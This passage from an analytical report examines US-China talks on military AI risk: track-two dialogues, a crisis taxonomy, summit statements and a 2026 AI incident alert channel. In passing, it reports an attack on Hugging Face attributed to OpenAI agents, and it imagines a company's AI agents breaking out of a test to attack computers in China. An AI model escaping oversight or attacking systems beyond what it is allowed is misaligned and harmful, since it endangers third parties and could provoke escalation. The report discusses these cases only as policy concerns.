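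By June 2026 the teams had met 14 times. Kahl has led the American side, and Xiao said the Chinese side draws on nearly 30 experts. At first each team wrote memos on how AI fails. Meserole explained that a country that thinks its rival doesn't know about these failures will expect the rival to rush, which gives the country a reason to neglect safety too. Each team learned from the memos that the other understood the problem. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games about accidents that either country could have caused, and Chinese and American players sometimes shared a team. In August 2024 the dialogue published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, for which each side wrote its own definitions so that readers could compare them.

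Another unofficial group met in Thailand in May 2024, while diplomats were holding the first government talks on AI in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) does not name the organisers, so this may be a separate series. The American participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon centre where Allen had worked. Another American, an anonymous former senior official, described an exercise in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. The players soon realised that nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the country had already shown how it tested its weapons. The former official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had come to discuss general principles. The group then discussed testing standards and how a country should investigate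 an accident so that its rival could trust the result.

The talks were sometimes uncomfortable. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent and asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

### Sorting the crises

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also produced a way of classifying crises. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides a crisis involving military AI into four phases: something starts the crisis, a machine acts, the act has effects, and the affected state responds. She lists three kinds of technical failure and four ways governments could use AI that could start a crisis. The examples in the table do not come from her article.

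| Origin | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Error in the AI model that engineers can identify | A drone misreads its map data and crosses a border |
| Technical failure | Error that they cannot identify, because the model is opaque or malicious | A weapon fires on a pilot and nobody can reconstruct why |
| Technical failure | Natural distortion of a signal | A solar storm makes a warning system report missiles |
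| Government use | Intentional disruption | An AI-controlled jammer blinds a radar on orders |
| Government use | Intentional destruction | A commander orders an AI-guided battery to shoot down a drone |
| Government use | Accidental or unauthorized disruption | A cyber tool spreads to a network that nobody meant to attack |
| Government use | Accidental or unauthorized destruction | A local officer launches an armed drone without permission |

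In Allen's drone scenario, both governments act deliberately and no technology fails. The shooting counts as intentional destruction if the weapon that fires uses AI. The flight disrupts and destroys nothing, so it fits none of the seven types, although Sisson says that a government may provoke a crisis without realising it. The danger comes in the response phase, when each government misreads the other's deliberate actions. Better software testing would not prevent such misreadings, though it could help with the faulty algorithm in the Thailand exercise.

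In his reply to Sisson, Kahl proposes steps that would not limit weapons, such as giving notice of drone-swarm exercises and agreeing on how to communicate when an AI system does something unintended. He also suggests a pledge that a human must authorize any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters. If both sides kept it, soldiers who saw a robot fire a warning shot would at least know that a person had decided to warn them. Sisson cautions that there is no accepted method for estimating how likely these crises are, so neither government can calculate the value of such talks.

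### Whether the unofficial talks matter

Schneider said in the webinar that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. Experts who spend years discussing AI accidents with foreigners, as the participants did, are also probably more worried about such accidents than most of their colleagues. Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, said at the same event that China was very concerned about the effects of an arms race and was restraining itself, but he was addressing Americans, as Allen's sources were in 2018.

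David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that unofficial talks leave governments with "total deniability". This lets officials explore ideas safely but also ignore the results. The 14 rounds held so far suggest that Beijing is content for its scholars to discuss military AI with Americans, but they do not show that the PLA would do so.

The evidence that these talks influenced governments comes mostly from people who took part. The former official at the Thailand meeting said that without track-two work, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. American participants briefed Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to do so again afterwards, but the former official could only hope that the Chinese side did the same. Qi writes that such dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but gives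 no example. Qi adds that their findings still need to get past bureaucratic barriers to reach military decision-making.

Kahl made the most specific claim, that the dialogue had identified human control over nuclear launches as a point of agreement and that Biden and Xi then endorsed the principle in Lima in November 2024. But by May 2024 the American government had already adopted it and was publicly urging China to do the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. The experts may have made the idea easier for Beijing to accept, but Chinese leaders could have heard it from American officials without them.

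## What the two governments have agreed since 2023

Diplomats led the first official talks on AI between the two governments, and trade negotiators have led the latest. Allen wanted the Pentagon and the PLA to talk directly, so who took part matters as well as what they agreed.

### From California to Lima

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through government talks. They announced no pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, or out of the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post, citing anonymous sources, had reported days earlier that they would. They did agree to resume military talks, which deal with encounters between ships and aircraft. Beijing had broken off those talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then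 Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Civilians, rather than military officers, were to handle the talks on AI.

The United States and China sent different kinds of officials to their talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American team's leaders were both technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. The ministry could have chosen one of its arms-control diplomats, who had already presented China's views on military AI at the United Nations, so its choice of Yang suggests that it saw the meeting mainly as a matter of relations with the United States. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions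 on technology and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments issued separate accounts, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House added that both had stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This second statement is broad enough to cover the drones Allen's sources worried about, but it commits neither government to any particular step. The nuclear statement is more precise, but it leaves a large gap because it covers only the decision to use the weapons. Lonergan (2026) warns in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI can create new dangers as it enters the forces and decision-making of two nuclear powers, even if neither gives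 a machine full control of the weapons. If a person in China ordered retaliation after a false alarm like the one in Allen's 2022 example, China would still have kept to the nuclear statement.

### Talks in the trade channel

The two countries' leaders took up AI again eighteen months later, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing. China's foreign ministry said on 19 May 2026 that he and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit presented the summit's results as part of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials have used ever since. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

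The dialogue began on 20 September in the New York offices of the bank JPMorgan Chase. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). They were meeting for the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the two sides' first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and said that follow-up work would stay within that mechanism. Diplomats had led the two governments' earlier AI talks in Geneva.

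Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the negotiators kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion, and a day later Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but the White House announced one late that night.

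*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American and Chinese texts of the agreement side by side, and they are almost identical. Both establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and provide for a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says its next exchange will occur "by November 2026". China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

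"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, although researchers normally keep the word for systems that far surpass human ability. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese official texts still use "AI", including Xinhua's first bulletin on the agreement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Since the White House treats the two terms as synonyms, the American and Chinese texts probably cover the same systems. Otherwise, the difference might matter when officials had to decide whether an event belonged in the channel, because the software in a cheap reconnaissance drone is AI but isn't superintelligent in the researchers' sense.

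In its own account of the presidents' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, Beijing added that the two countries should jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI" and keep AI under human control. Those lines do not mention armed forces.

### What would trigger an alert

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted this the day after the summit, and it was still true in mid-November. By then Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

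In September Bessent told CNBC that he hoped to start work on protocols for the main dangers, and he gave as examples runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). In the same interview he blamed the management of the American company OpenAI for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The channel is poorly suited to Allen's drone scenario. No model malfunctions or escapes in that scenario, so neither government would have the kind of incident Bessent described to report. If the officials who negotiated the channel also staff it, a warning would reach people who do not command aircraft.

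The channel would work better in a case that Allen's sources did not describe. If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked computers in China, Chinese officials could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick warning might stop them, if they believed it. Such retaliation would also be unintended escalation, so the September agreement addresses the kind of mistake that worried the officials Allen cited, but in civilian computer networks instead of contested airspace.

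Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that make rivals more transparent to each other. Arms control would need a limit, for instance on how many armed drones each state deploys or on what a drone may do without an operator. The 2026 agreement sets no such limit and has no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan observes that it would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them.

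A hotline agreement is easier to reach because there is nothing to monitor, so it avoids the obstacle to arms control that the PLA scholar described to Allen. But China's consent is also weaker evidence of fear, because both states in the payoff table could sign the September text without changing any weapons programme.

Confidence-building measures can still be specific. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could explain themselves quickly. In 1972 their navies agreed on rules for manoeuvring near each other and on signals for announcing a ship's next move. Similar rules could settle in advance how governments should interpret the downing of a drone, which a hotline would let them discuss only afterwards.

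In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American specialists in military AI, proposed an agreement of this sort for autonomous systems. Kahl's suggestions from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are similar. Lonergan also judges the new talks by whether they could reduce the risk of accidental escalation, and she thinks both countries worry most about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons. None of these ideas appears in the published terms of the September agreement.

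### Shenzhen

Bessent described his plans for the next exchange in a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) likewise lists the alert channel and the sharing of test methods as the dialogue's tasks.

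It is unclear from the public record whether officials then held the exchange as a separate session. Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting on 19 November (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*) does not mention one. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain "under human control". Bessent, who went on the trip, told CNBC a day later about a separate agreement between the presidents on military AI.

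Bessent said in an interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. This would be the first understanding on military AI between the two countries' leaders since Lima, and it would go well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent is the only source for it. Xinhua's account contains nothing about armies or weapons, and Xi had used the phrase about human control in July without any military meaning. Bessent may have been describing a separate exchange that Beijing left out, or he may have read more into the phrase than Xi intended. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by late November how the agreement would work.

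Bessent also described its scope in two ways, first as "any" military decision and then, twice, as "major" actions or operations. Neither version would prevent the clash in Allen's drone scenario. A rule for major operations would not apply, because both sides think their acts are minor. A rule for every decision would apply, but human commanders already order both the flight and the shot. Like the pledge Kahl proposed, that rule would help only with the robot's warning shot.

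### The summits on military AI

Both countries have also had three chances to endorse non-binding international texts on military AI, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the series.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to use military AI responsibly | Endorsed | Endorsed |
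| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action", which includes human control over nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

About 60 countries supported the Seoul blueprint. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. China supported the vaguest of the three texts and declined the two more detailed ones, which resembles its conduct in the talks on autonomous weapons. In The Hague, the United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI, which China did not join.

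China's refusal to endorse the blueprint in Seoul seems odd, because Xi accepted human control over nuclear use in Lima only two months later. The reason may be that the blueprint extends human control to the steps that inform a nuclear decision, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. Or Beijing may have preferred to settle the matter with Washington as an equal rather than endorse a text that others had drafted.

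### Shared worry or steadier relations

Much of this record supports Allen's claim. China warned in its 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Xi later endorsed a limit on machines in nuclear decisions, and in September 2026 China accepted an incident channel within a week of the American proposal. Beijing could have held out for concessions on chips but did not, and it would have had little use for such a channel if it saw no danger in a rival's AI.

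But China might have wanted better relations. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting lists AI as a subject on which the two countries can cooperate, after drug control, the return of illegal immigrants and online fraud. Chinese officials treat the truce with Washington as valuable in itself, and it is not secure. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts saw new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a brief hug between the presidents while the dispute over chips went on. The AI exchange was due in November, but the Chinese account of a video call between He and Bessent on 6 November dealt only with trade (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026)).

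China also gains standing from the talks. In May its foreign ministry described the two countries as the "two leading AI powers", and a dialogue limited to the two confirms that description. The dialogue also gives Beijing an argument against export controls. The state newspaper China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) endorsed the dialogue as a way to avoid misjudgment and accused Washington of preaching cooperation on AI while restricting China's access to technology.

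These motives can coexist with worry, so China's concessions are more useful evidence, and so far it has made very few. It has not publicly accepted a limit on any weapon beyond the decision to use nuclear arms, said how the PLA tests its AI, or put officers at the head of an AI delegation. This record fits a government that wants calm and recognition, but it also fits a worried government whose army insists on secrecy, as the PLA's earlier refusals to discuss AI risk suggest. Talks on drones would help distinguish the two, because a government that feared an accident would then have a reason to send officers.

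Trump, like Beijing, has kept the talks away from that subject. He has left them to his Treasury secretary. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).
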